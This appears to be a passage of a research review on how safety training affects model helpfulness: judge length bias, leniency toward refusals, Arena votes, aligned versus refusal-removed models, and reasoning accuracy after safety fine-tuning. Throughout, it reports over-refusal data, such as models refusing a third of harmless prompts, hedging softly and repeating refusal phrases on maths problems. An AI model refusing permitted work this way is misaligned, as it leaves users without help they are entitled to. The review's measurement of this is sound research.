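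Pasch suggests that safety training led the judges to treat such refusals as responsible behaviour, but the study doesn't test this. A judge's instructions can also affect its ratings. For dangerous requests, the scoring guide in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) favours a clear, brief refusal and penalises a long one that repeats risky content. A judge following this guide would reward the kind of answer that Arena users rejected.

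Different judges also prefer different refusals. Zheng and colleagues scored their five kinds of reply with five reward models and GPT-4o. When the prompt came with a malicious motive, several ranked a flat refusal first. Many of them ranked the vague but cooperative reply last, although people preferred it to every other kind of refusal.

Whether leniency toward refusals is a mistake depends on the request. A judge may be right to prefer a refusal over burglary instructions, even if the user who asked for them disagrees, but it overlooks a real loss when it excuses a refusal to tell a harmless joke. Pasch's second study does not split the judges' verdicts by prompt sensitivity, so it can't show how much of the leniency involves harmless requests.

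### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Length bias exaggerates the loss when safety training shortens answers, but leniency towards refusals hides some of it when the training causes more of them. The net error depends on the size of each bias and on how much the training changes length and refusals:

error = (excess credit for length × shortening) − (leniency × extra refusals)

The excess and the leniency both compare the judge's ratings with people's. Shortening is the average loss of length, in standard deviations, and extra refusals are the additional share of prompts that the tuned version refuses. A positive error means the drop in the judge's ratings is larger than people would report.

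In Pasch's estimates, Llama gave 3 points more than users did for each standard deviation of length, and took 10 points less off for an ethical refusal. GPT-4o gave 5 points less for length and took 21 points less off for a refusal. Here is what those figures would imply for two invented sets of harmless prompts:

| Prompts | Extra refusals | Shortening | Error with Llama 3 70B | Error with GPT-4o |
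|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 2% | 0.4 | +1.0 points | −2.4 points |
| Requests that only sound dangerous | 30% | 0.6 | −1.2 points | −9.3 points |

Llama would overstate the loss on everyday requests and understate it on the other requests. GPT-4o would understate it on both, because it rewarded length less than users did and also rated refusals leniently. So the direction of the error can change with the prompts or the judge.

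Correcting for length alone could also make the estimate of the drop less accurate. With Llama on the second set of prompts, the excess credit for length adds 1.8 points to the judged drop and leniency removes 3.0, so the judged drop is 1.2 points too small. Correcting only for length would make it 3.0 points too small.

These numbers are rough because they assume that Pasch's averages apply equally to harmless prompts and that the regression measured causal effects, even though longer answers usually contain more information. They also use Arena voters as the standard. Hou and colleagues found that researchers judging scientific answers had no clear preference for length, so by those researchers' standard both judges here might look biased towards long answers. To find a particular judge's net error, a researcher would need human ratings on the same prompts, with refusals recorded separately.

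### How much shorter moderated answers are

For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive prompts in 13 languages. They counted a reply as moderated if it refused outright ("hard" moderation) or if it was evasive, incomplete, misleading or full of disclaimers ("soft" moderation). Moderated replies were about 50% shorter on average. Among models accessed over the internet, the median moderated reply was 398 characters, 56% shorter than the median of 906 for other replies.

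Soft moderation was much more common than outright refusal. On hate speech, for example, the models refused 8.5% of prompts but gave softly moderated replies to 52.5%. Removing every explicit refusal may therefore still leave many short, cautious answers in the data.

But the 56% figure doesn't measure how safety training affects length. The moderated and unmoderated replies were mostly to different prompts, and a hateful one-line statement may call for a shorter reply than a question about politics. The team also measured length in characters, and the same content takes fewer characters in Chinese than in English, so the comparison could be skewed if moderation rates differed between languages. Measuring the effect of training would require the same model's answers to the same prompts before and after training.

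### What a vote measures

Arena votes have a similar limitation, because they usually compare models from different developers. Pasch's first regression adjusted for each model's average popularity, but a model might be especially weak on the topics it tends to refuse. Its refusals would then replace answers that would have been poor anyway, and the refusal penalty would overstate what the user lost.

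Users also choose what to ask, and refusals can influence that choice. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site that sets no prompts of its own. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used data from the site, later renamed LMArena, to build a discrete choice model, which assigns each option a value and predicts that people will choose higher-valued options more often. Their model covers both whether a user writes a risky prompt and which answer the user prefers, given that a language model may refuse.

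In one study, proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open ones, but also refused more. This let weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. A developer can lose users because of refusals even when its model is better. But losing users who make risky requests is a commercial loss, which is different from the model becoming less useful for harmless work.

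The voters are not typical users either. Caoui describes them as disproportionately researchers, engineers and early adopters. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of the English-language comparisons in that study, while their share of ChatGPT conversations fell from 12% to about 5% between 2024 and 2025. The average answer on the site also grew from 563 tokens in summer 2024 to 995 in spring and summer 2025. A two-sentence refusal now stands out more than it used to, so a penalty estimated from older votes may no longer apply.

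Votes are also a poor measure of safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) checked people's choices in 5,168 comparisons of medical answers against clinicians' ratings of the same answers. The preferred answer was less safe on the harmlessness criterion in only 4% of comparisons, but it was no safer than the other answer in 46%.

This matters most when the request is harmful. If the untuned version explains how to break into a house and the tuned version refuses, the user may well vote for the explanation. The tuned version then loses the comparison for doing what it was trained to do. Only votes on requests that deserve a full answer can count towards an alignment tax, but Pasch's 37-point penalty averages over those requests and the ones that should be refused.

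## Aligned and unaligned versions compared at equal length

Comparing two versions of the same model largely avoids the differences between developers that complicate Arena votes. Yoon and colleagues made this comparison for four open models, then repeated their main calculation on answers of similar length.

### Four models and their unaligned versions

The models are Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B. The aligned version of each is the released model, and the unaligned version is the same model with its refusal behaviour removed. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, 100 each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. OR-Bench-Hard's prompts are especially hard to tell from harmful ones. The length check covers 7,200 pairs of answers in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

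Both versions answered with a system prompt, a standing instruction before every question, to "Be concise and accurate". Without it, answers would probably be longer, and the two versions might differ more in length.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, on a five-point scale from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better, with a tie in the middle. A strong preference counts for more than a slight one, so Safety Cost is a weighted win rate for the unaligned version. The judge was instructed to prefer the answer that fulfils more of the request, give no credit for refusing or moralising, look for missing important information, and value concision. Pasch found that model judges were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but these instructions should make such leniency less likely.

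### Safety Cost and parity

These are the average Safety Costs over the three prompt sets, where 50% is parity. Qwen3 is in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without reasoning first:

| Model | English | Five other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

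A positive Safety Cost need not be a net loss. Gemma's 36.8% outside English means that the aligned version received 63.2% of the weighted score. The full results add French and Ukrainian, which gives 96 combinations of model, language and prompt set. The unaligned version scored above 50% in only 20 of them, and 14 of those involve Llama.

Whether Qwen3 scores above or below parity depends on how it runs. Its English average is 57.4% in non-thinking mode but 41.3% in the full results, apparently because those figures come from its reasoning mode.

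A Safety Cost below 50% doesn't show that safety training made a model more useful either, because removing the refusals can damage the model. On ordinary multilingual tests, the removal lowered Gemma's average score by 3.8 points, Qwen3's by 3.7, Qwen2.5's by 0.9 and Llama's by 0.4. Some of the aligned Gemma's wins may therefore come from damage to the unaligned version.

In an English safety test, Llama's unaligned version gave unsafe replies only 30% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the other three unaligned models. Llama's two versions may score about the same partly because they behave alike.

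Yoon and colleagues conclude that users who write in languages other than English consistently lose more utility to safety than those who write in English. In these averages, that clearly holds for Gemma and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama, and Qwen3 shows the reverse. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to its safety behaviour activating less often outside English.

### The gap at similar lengths

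The team divided the token count of the unaligned answer in each pair by that of the aligned one. The median ratio was close to 1. They then kept only the pairs with a ratio between 0.67 and 1.5, which made up 66% of the data, and recalculated the gap between English and the other languages.

| Model | Median length ratio, English | Median length ratio, other languages (average) | Gap, all pairs | Gap, similar length |
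|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 1.01 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.90 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.26 | 1.19 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

At similar response lengths, the gap in Safety Cost between English and other languages shrank by 31% for Gemma and 27% for Qwen2.5. These reductions concern only the difference between languages, so they don't show that length accounts for about 30% of the Safety Cost itself. The length check gives no Safety Cost for any single language at similar lengths. Gemma's remaining gap of 13.3 points would fit a Safety Cost of 17.5% in English and 30.8% elsewhere, in which case matching lengths lowered the Safety Cost outside English. It would fit 25% and 38.3% equally well, in which case matching raised the Safety Cost in every language.

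Yoon and colleagues point out that the unaligned versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 did not generally give longer answers than the aligned ones outside English, so verbosity can't easily explain their higher scores there. But the gap in Safety Cost between English and other languages also depends on the English scores, and in English Gemma's aligned answers were typically about 40% longer than its unaligned ones. A judge that favours length would have raised the aligned version's scores in English, hiding part of the loss there and widening the gap.

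The English results fit this pattern across the four models. The longer a model's unaligned answers were relative to its aligned ones, the higher its Safety Cost. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the judge may have been right to prefer the longer answers for their content. The team also describes the 30% of the gap as "length-linked informativeness" rather than pure bias, meaning that longer answers won partly because they contained more information.

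### Matching also removes refusals

The gap may also be smaller because matching discards many refusals. In one example, a user asks about homemade explosives in past conflicts. The aligned Llama refuses in 16 words, while the unaligned version gives a historical overview of more than 100 words. The judge finds several factual errors in the overview but still calls it significantly better. The matched calculation leaves out pairs like this because their lengths fall far outside the permitted range, even though the aligned version didn't answer the user's question.

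Refusals were also more common outside English. On OR-Bench-Hard, the aligned Gemma refused 22% of prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while its unaligned version refused none. Dropping short refusals therefore removes more losses from the other languages than from English, and that alone would narrow the gap.

The published refusal rates allow a rough estimate of how much. Let r be the share of prompts that the aligned version refuses and the unaligned version answers, and let c be the Safety Cost on all other prompts. If the refusals lose outright, then:

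Safety Cost = r × 100% + (1 − r) × c

For Gemma in English, r is 12.3% and the Safety Cost is 17.5%, so c is (17.5 − 12.3) ÷ 0.877, or about 6%. In the other five languages, r averages 21.3% and the Safety Cost 36.8%, which puts c at about 20%. Without refusals, the gap would be about 14 points. The same calculation for Qwen2.5 and Llama gives:

| Model | Gap, all pairs | Gap, similar length | Estimated gap without refusals |
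|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.3 | 13.3 | about 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.9 | 8.0 | about 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | −0.4 | about 0 |

Removing refusals could thus produce nearly the whole reduction, even if the judge had no preference for length among the remaining answers. The agreement might be a coincidence, since matching discarded 34% of all pairs and refusals were only some of the discarded pairs. Some refusals may also have been long enough to remain after matching. But given this estimate, the 30% can't be read as the share of the gap that comes from verbosity. Separating the effect of refusals from that of verbosity would require a length check on only the prompts that both versions answered.

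Political scientists know this problem from experiments on people. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results by controlling for something the treatment could have changed. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which White and colleagues emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. Comparing how friendly the replies were leaves out the officials who didn't reply, and the name affected which officials replied. Safety training likewise affects which answers are so short that a length-matched comparison excludes them.

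### What a matched comparison can estimate

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing treated and untreated people who have the same value of a variable that the treatment affects generally has no causal meaning, unless that value would have been the same with or without the treatment. Matching pairs of answers by length is safer in this respect than most such comparisons, because a researcher can check this condition by running both versions of the model on every prompt and keeping the prompts where the lengths are similar. Apart from random variation between answers, the result is a fair estimate of the effect on those prompts.

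Comparing the two versions at equal length doesn't show how much of the overall effect is due to length. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) discusses comparing the effect in the group where the mediator stays the same with the effect in the group where it changes. Because the groups contain different cases, the difference in effect may have nothing to do with the mediator. Prompts where both versions write about the same amount may be less sensitive to alignment for reasons unrelated to length.

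The matched groups can also differ between languages. If Gemma refuses half of the hardest prompts in Vietnamese but only a fifth in English, the remaining Vietnamese prompts will tend to be milder. The recalculated gap is then between effects measured on different sets of prompts, even though every language started with translations of the same questions.

Equal length doesn't guarantee equal content either. If safety training replaces two useful steps with a warning of the same length, the pair stays in the matched data and the loss still counts. That is desirable for measuring harm to users, but matching on length doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of information.

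### Information and length in the judge's verdicts

Many losses involved no refusal. To find out why the judge preferred one answer, Yoon and colleagues had a language model label each of the judge's explanations with one to three reasons, such as wider coverage, clearer structure or fewer mistakes. Informativeness was the main reason.

One example concerns testing security cameras. Both versions of Qwen2.5 answered fully, and the judge slightly preferred the unaligned one because it included extra checks, such as camera movement and links to the alarm. The preferred answer had more steps (14 against 10) but fewer words (roughly 145 against 160), so the judge rewarded coverage rather than length in this case.

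The labels are weaker evidence than they may seem, because an explanation need not reveal what caused the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared twelve model judges with them. When a judge disagreed with the human verdict, people who read only its explanation could still identify the judge's choice 87% of the time, so an explanation can consistently support a verdict that human raters rejected. Similarly, an explanation could cite better coverage for a choice that length had influenced.

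In the same data, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. For overall quality, this excess preference was almost zero when lengths differed by less than 25%, but reached 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. Some of it may be a reaction to content rather than length. If GPT-5-mini behaves similarly, keeping only pairs with length ratios from 0.67 to 1.5 removes those where length bias is likely to be largest.

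The excess also varied by language. GPT-5, the larger model from the same family as Yoon's judge, chose the longer answer 4.4 points less often than people did in English, but 12.4 points more often in Spanish and 9.3 points more often in Urdu. The language samples differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so language may not be the cause. Still, a judge whose length bias varies by language could create or hide a gap in Safety Cost between languages.

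*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges, including GPT-5-mini, compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons. After the team had the models revise every summary to close to 10% of the article's length, the longer one won about 57%. Revising the summaries avoids discarding pairs, but it can change their content, and the team notes that summaries of equal length can still cover different amounts of information. Without human ratings, the drop from 74% to 57% can't show how much of the original preference for longer summaries was a mistake.

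By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found little sign of length bias in 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a standard set of answers with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They did not test Yoon's judge, GPT-5-mini, but the correlation for the newer GPT-5.4-mini was 0.005. The size of any length bias in GPT-5-mini therefore remains unclear.

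### Agreement with human raters

Yoon and colleagues also compared their judge with people. Three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, each rated about 100 pairs without seeing the judge's decisions. Counting a tie as a verdict, the judge and the rater agreed on 76% to 78% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.63 to 0.66. When neither called a tie, they chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of cases. Only 20 of the 67 disagreements were over which response won. In the rest, one called a tie and the other did not.

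This makes it unlikely that the judge's preferences are mostly an artefact. It is weaker evidence about length, because the team did not check whether the judge's disagreements with people depended on which answer was longer. Each language also had only one rater, so the team could not measure how often two people would have agreed.

GPT-5.2 rejudged 1,800 of the pairs, and its average win rates in each of four languages were within 2.5 points of GPT-5-mini's. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share the same biases.

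### Ordinary prompts and newly trained models

If damage from removing the refusals explained the gap between languages, the gap should appear on ordinary prompts too. Yoon and colleagues ran both versions on 300 everyday instructions unrelated to safety. Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to −0.1. Most of the gap therefore depends on prompts that sound dangerous, although about a third of Gemma's remained. Yoon and colleagues don't report answer lengths for this test, so the two versions may have differed in length mainly on the sensitive prompts.

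The team also trained two new models from Qwen3-8B-Base, which avoids editing a finished model. The base model had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Both new models trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, plus 20,000 further examples each. The unaligned model's further examples were additional ordinary instructions in the same mix of languages, while the aligned model's were English safety examples, including harmful prompts to refuse and harmless ones that resemble them.

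GPT-5-mini then compared the two models' answers to 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts per language, judging each pair once in random order. The team left out Korean because the new models often wrote garbled text in it.

| Language | Safety Cost, newly trained pair | Safety Cost, released Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
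| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

In English, safety training left the new model 7.9 points below parity. With 300 prompts, the standard error is at most about 2.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain this result. The English figure for the released Qwen3 is almost the same, which supports using edited models in place of genuinely unaligned ones, at least in this family. The two methods give different results for Chinese, which the team attributes to the large amount of Chinese in the released model's safety training.

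In the other four languages, the judge preferred the aligned model. The safety examples were all in English, which may explain why they did little harm in those languages, but not why the aligned model won. The training data differed in more than safety, because the safety examples replaced 20,000 multilingual instructions. If the answers in the two sets differed in length or detail, the models could have learned that difference along with the safety behaviour.

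The 7.9-point loss in English is cleaner evidence of a safety-utility tradeoff than the comparisons with edited models. But the paper reports no answer lengths for the new pair, so how much of the loss is due to length is unknown.

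## Losses measured by right answers

Tests with right answers don't need a judge of helpfulness, so if accuracy falls after a safety fine-tune, length bias can't be the reason. Some researchers use a language model to compare answers with the key, but the model only checks whether they match.

Early evidence of such losses came from training on human preferences in general, not just safety. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that OpenAI's InstructGPT did worse on some reading comprehension and translation tests after this training. Mixing in more of the original training text greatly reduced the loss. In 2024, Lin and colleagues reduced a similar loss by averaging a model's weights from before and after the training.

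Recent studies mostly test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

### One model and two sets of safety data

Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs (passes through the data). They trained one version on the DirectRefusal set, where the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!", and the other on SafeChain's longer examples.

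The accuracy tests were AIME24 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (a wider range of mathematics problems). The last row shows how often a classifier rated the model's answers to 1,000 other risky prompts as harmful.

| Test | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (30 questions) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (198 questions) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
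| MATH500 (500 questions) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average accuracy | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

With DirectRefusal, the model got 214 fewer MATH500 problems right, far too many to be due to chance. Its average accuracy was lower than the 40.8% of the ordinary Qwen model that s1.1-32B was made from. The 7-point loss with SafeChain is less certain. The average gives AIME24's 30 questions as much weight as MATH500's 500, so a difference of three AIME24 questions accounts for nearly half of the loss. But accuracy also fell on the other two tests.

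Huang and colleagues tested two more models on GPQA only:

| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Accuracy | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | Accuracy | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

After training on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resemble text the trained model would produce itself. LIMO-32B lost 8 points after training on the same data and became no safer.

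### Why other studies find smaller losses

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found little or no loss when they trained two smaller DeepSeek models on their full set of 40,000 safety examples and ran six mathematics and coding tests. The 7B model's accuracy changed by less than 2 points on three tests and rose on two others, and it answered two fewer questions correctly on AIME24. The 8B model lost 3.4 points on MATH500 but answered eight more questions correctly on AIME24.

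Huang and colleagues present their results as contradicting this, but their DeepSeek model also lost almost nothing with SafeChain. The two teams therefore mainly disagree about whether the result holds for other models. Their training data also differed, because Huang and colleagues used only harmful prompts from SafeChain, which includes harmless ones too.

Jiang and colleagues also trained their models on the same 40,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which contained no reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 7B model fell from 39.3% to 14.5% and the 8B model from 40.4% to 17.4%. These versions were much safer than the SafeChain ones. On one set of harmful requests, the 7B model gave safe responses 95% of the time, compared with 53% after SafeChain. Huang and colleagues also found that the data with almost no reasoning improved safety more but reduced accuracy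 more.

The training method also matters. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on the DirectRefusal dataset using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B went from 74.5% to 74.3%. Across the seven models, the change ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.9. By contrast, Xie and colleagues updated all the weights of s1.1-7B when they trained it on the same dataset, and its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

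Another likely factor is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) got the best balance of safety and accuracy at a rate of 0.000005, and reasoning declined markedly at higher rates. Huang and colleagues used a rate ten times as high, as did Xie and colleagues.

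The 31-point loss therefore comes from one training recipe, and safety training does not always cause a loss that large. But gentler training can also improve safety less. After LoRA training on DirectRefusal, Qwen3-4B still gave harmful responses to 33% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard safety test, compared with 38% before. If training hardly changes a model's behaviour, a small loss of accuracy is little evidence that the model can be made safe without losing more.

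### Shorter reasoning as a cause of error

Length can still matter in these tests, because a model that reasons in writing can use each step to work out the next. If safety training teaches it to stop early, it may have to guess the answer.

Such an error would be part of the indirect effect through length, but a researcher should not remove it when correcting for length, because the user still gets a wrong answer.

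One example from Huang and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f", and it found one after about 900 words of reasoning. After SafeChain training, the model reasoned for about half as long and wrongly concluded that there was no direct equivalent.

Cutting a model off partway through its reasoning is different from teaching it to reason briefly. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% on basic mathematics using about 6,000 tokens per answer, but 53.5% when limited to 1,024 tokens. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% using about 380 tokens per answer.

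Safety training shortens reasoning, even on questions unrelated to safety. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) counted the tokens that Qwen3-8B used on GPQA and AIME after several kinds of safety training. The table lists these counts beside the accuracy that Lee and colleagues measured for the same model and datasets. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning about safety policies, and SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short reminder about safety.

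| Safety training | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 50.7% | 14,895 | 74.2% |
| SafePath | 4,869 | 61.2% | 11,817 | 74.6% |
| STAR-1 | 3,449 | 57.8% | 12,338 | 72.5% |
| SafeChain | 5,105 | 58.2% | 12,533 | 70.0% |

STAR-1 cut reasoning on GPQA by more than half, yet accuracy rose. On AIME, reasoning was 16% to 21% shorter, and accuracy ranged from slightly higher to 4 points lower. The two teams trained their models separately, so the models with these accuracies may not have used exactly this many tokens. Still, the figures suggest that a model can drop a lot of reasoning without making more mistakes.

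Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the safety examples, measured in tokens. They trained four models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones, and averaged accuracy over MATH500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench.

| Reasoning in the safety examples | Average example length | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | | 58.4% | 47.2% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
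| Long | 397 | 58.9% | 41.9% | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Short | 155 | 59.7% | 42.8% | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 17 | 58.4% | 44.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% |

All four models were slightly more accurate with short reasoning than with long reasoning. Both kinds cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from at least 52% to less than 13%. Xie and colleagues cite this study as evidence that shorter safety reasoning gives a better tradeoff, but the differences in accuracy are under 2 points, so it is safer to conclude that short reasoning works about as well as long.

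Leaving the reasoning out entirely was far worse for the two largest models, which lost 13 and 19 points, and it did not improve the 7B model's safety. Including some reasoning in the examples therefore seems to matter more than including a lot of it.

Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the reasoning from their refusals and leaving the harmless examples unchanged. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 64.1% accuracy with this data and 67.6% when the refusals included reasoning. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's habits, although the experiment can't confirm that.

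None of these studies shows how much of a fall in accuracy comes from shorter reasoning. A technique from Jiang and colleagues could help measure this. To test whether longer reasoning makes answers safer, they used a program that replaces the end marker whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, and can add a word such as "Wait", so the model continues. If the same treatment restored a safety-trained model's accuracy on mathematics, that would be good evidence that shorter reasoning had caused the loss.

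### Wrong answers from a model that still has the ability

A model can also score low because it doesn't answer problems it could solve. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-7B fell from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH500. Xie and colleagues found that the trained model often repeated phrases such as "I should not answer this question" in reply to harmless prompts. They say this repetition also explains why its MATH500 answers shared so little wording with the original model's. Some of the 71-point loss may therefore come from refusals rather than lost ability.

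Zhang and colleagues' results without reasoning are similarly odd. The 32B model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH500 and from 71.7% to 52.5% on AIME24, while its coding score rose slightly. AIME24 is much harder, so a model that had become worse at mathematics should still score lower there than on MATH500. The nearly equal scores suggest that the model skipped its reasoning on many of the easier problems or didn't give an answer in the expected form. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, lost 38 points on coding and none on AIME24.

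Problems with the answer format can also make the starting score too low. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the untuned 7B model scored 39.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It scored over 62% after either kind of safety training, including the kind that had ruined its LiveCodeBench score. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured the same untuned model at 89.6% on HumanEval. The 39.0% therefore probably reflects how the test was set up, and the apparent gain is weak evidence of better coding ability.

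Token limits create another problem because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. The reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%. The reasoning model may often have run out of tokens before it finished answering. With a tight limit, safety training that shortens the reasoning could even raise a score by letting the model finish.

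### Methods that reduce the loss

Several methods from 2026 try to keep the safety data close to the way the model already writes. Xie and colleagues have the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original example. In one experiment with 600 examples, rewriting all of them raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

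Lee and colleagues have the model write its own training examples. They tell it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then save its reasoning and refusal. A safety classifier removes any unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. It also trains on its own answers to harmless prompts. Training on another model's examples can lower scores even when the two models are similar in size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when it trained on examples written by a DeepSeek model.

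Reinforcement learning is an alternative to training on fixed examples. *Beyond SFT* (2025) recommends it after finding that supervised safety data can reduce accuracy on science and mathematics tests, depending on the quality of the data. Sun and colleagues combine it with a rule for resolving conflicts between safety and reasoning. At each step, they calculate the change in the weights that would most improve safety, s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two point in opposing directions, they remove the part of s that works against r:

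s′ = s − [min(0, s · r) ÷ |r|²] × r

For example, if s is (3, −2) and r is (0, 1), then s · r is −2 and s′ is (3, 0). The safety update keeps its first component and loses the second, which would have harmed reasoning. When s · r is zero or positive, s is unchanged. The protection is approximate because it assumes small steps and depends on the reasoning tasks used in training.

The table compares each method with ordinary supervised training on existing safety data, which is DirectRefusal in the first four rows and STAR-1 in the last two. The studies use different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

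| Study | Model | Before | Ordinary safety training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 74.3% | 77.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 62.9% | 67.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.3% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

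The new methods also made the models much safer. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38% to 10%, so its higher accuracy did not come from weak safety training. Xie and colleagues got their best result by combining their rewritten data with a form of LoRA, which brought s1.1-7B's average to 59.2%, slightly above its original score. The model also gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful prompts.

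An average can still hide a loss on one kind of task. Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability, but the 7B model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench. Their largest model, the 671B-parameter DeepSeek-R1, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### What accuracy tests miss

These tests leave out open-ended requests, so a model could keep its full score on all of them and still lecture the user or omit the allergy warning from its advice about wasps. Finding such losses requires human raters or a model judge, so length bias could again affect the results.

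Accuracy tests also miss most over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested a published 7B model trained on STAR-1. Its average accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 58.4% for the untuned model, but it refused 34.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 0.8%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 0.2 points but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.8% to 32%.

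The newer methods vary in how often they lead models to refuse harmless prompts. With Lee and colleagues' method, Qwen3-4B refused 2.8% of the harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues' 7B model at first refused 48% across three sets of harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced that to 22%, compared with 5% for the untuned model.

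## Published judge-scored estimates reread for length

Several teams have published judged helpfulness scores for safety-trained models, but they rarely publish the lengths of the answers. Without lengths, nobody can divide a drop in score into length bias, justified effects of length, and other losses. A simpler test, which needs less information, is to calculate how strongly the judge would have to favour longer answers for length to account for the whole drop.

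### The length coefficient that would erase a drop

Suppose the tuned version loses only because its answers are shorter. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of its win rate would then equal the length coefficient times the length difference, with nothing left for quality to explain. The coefficient that would erase the drop is therefore:

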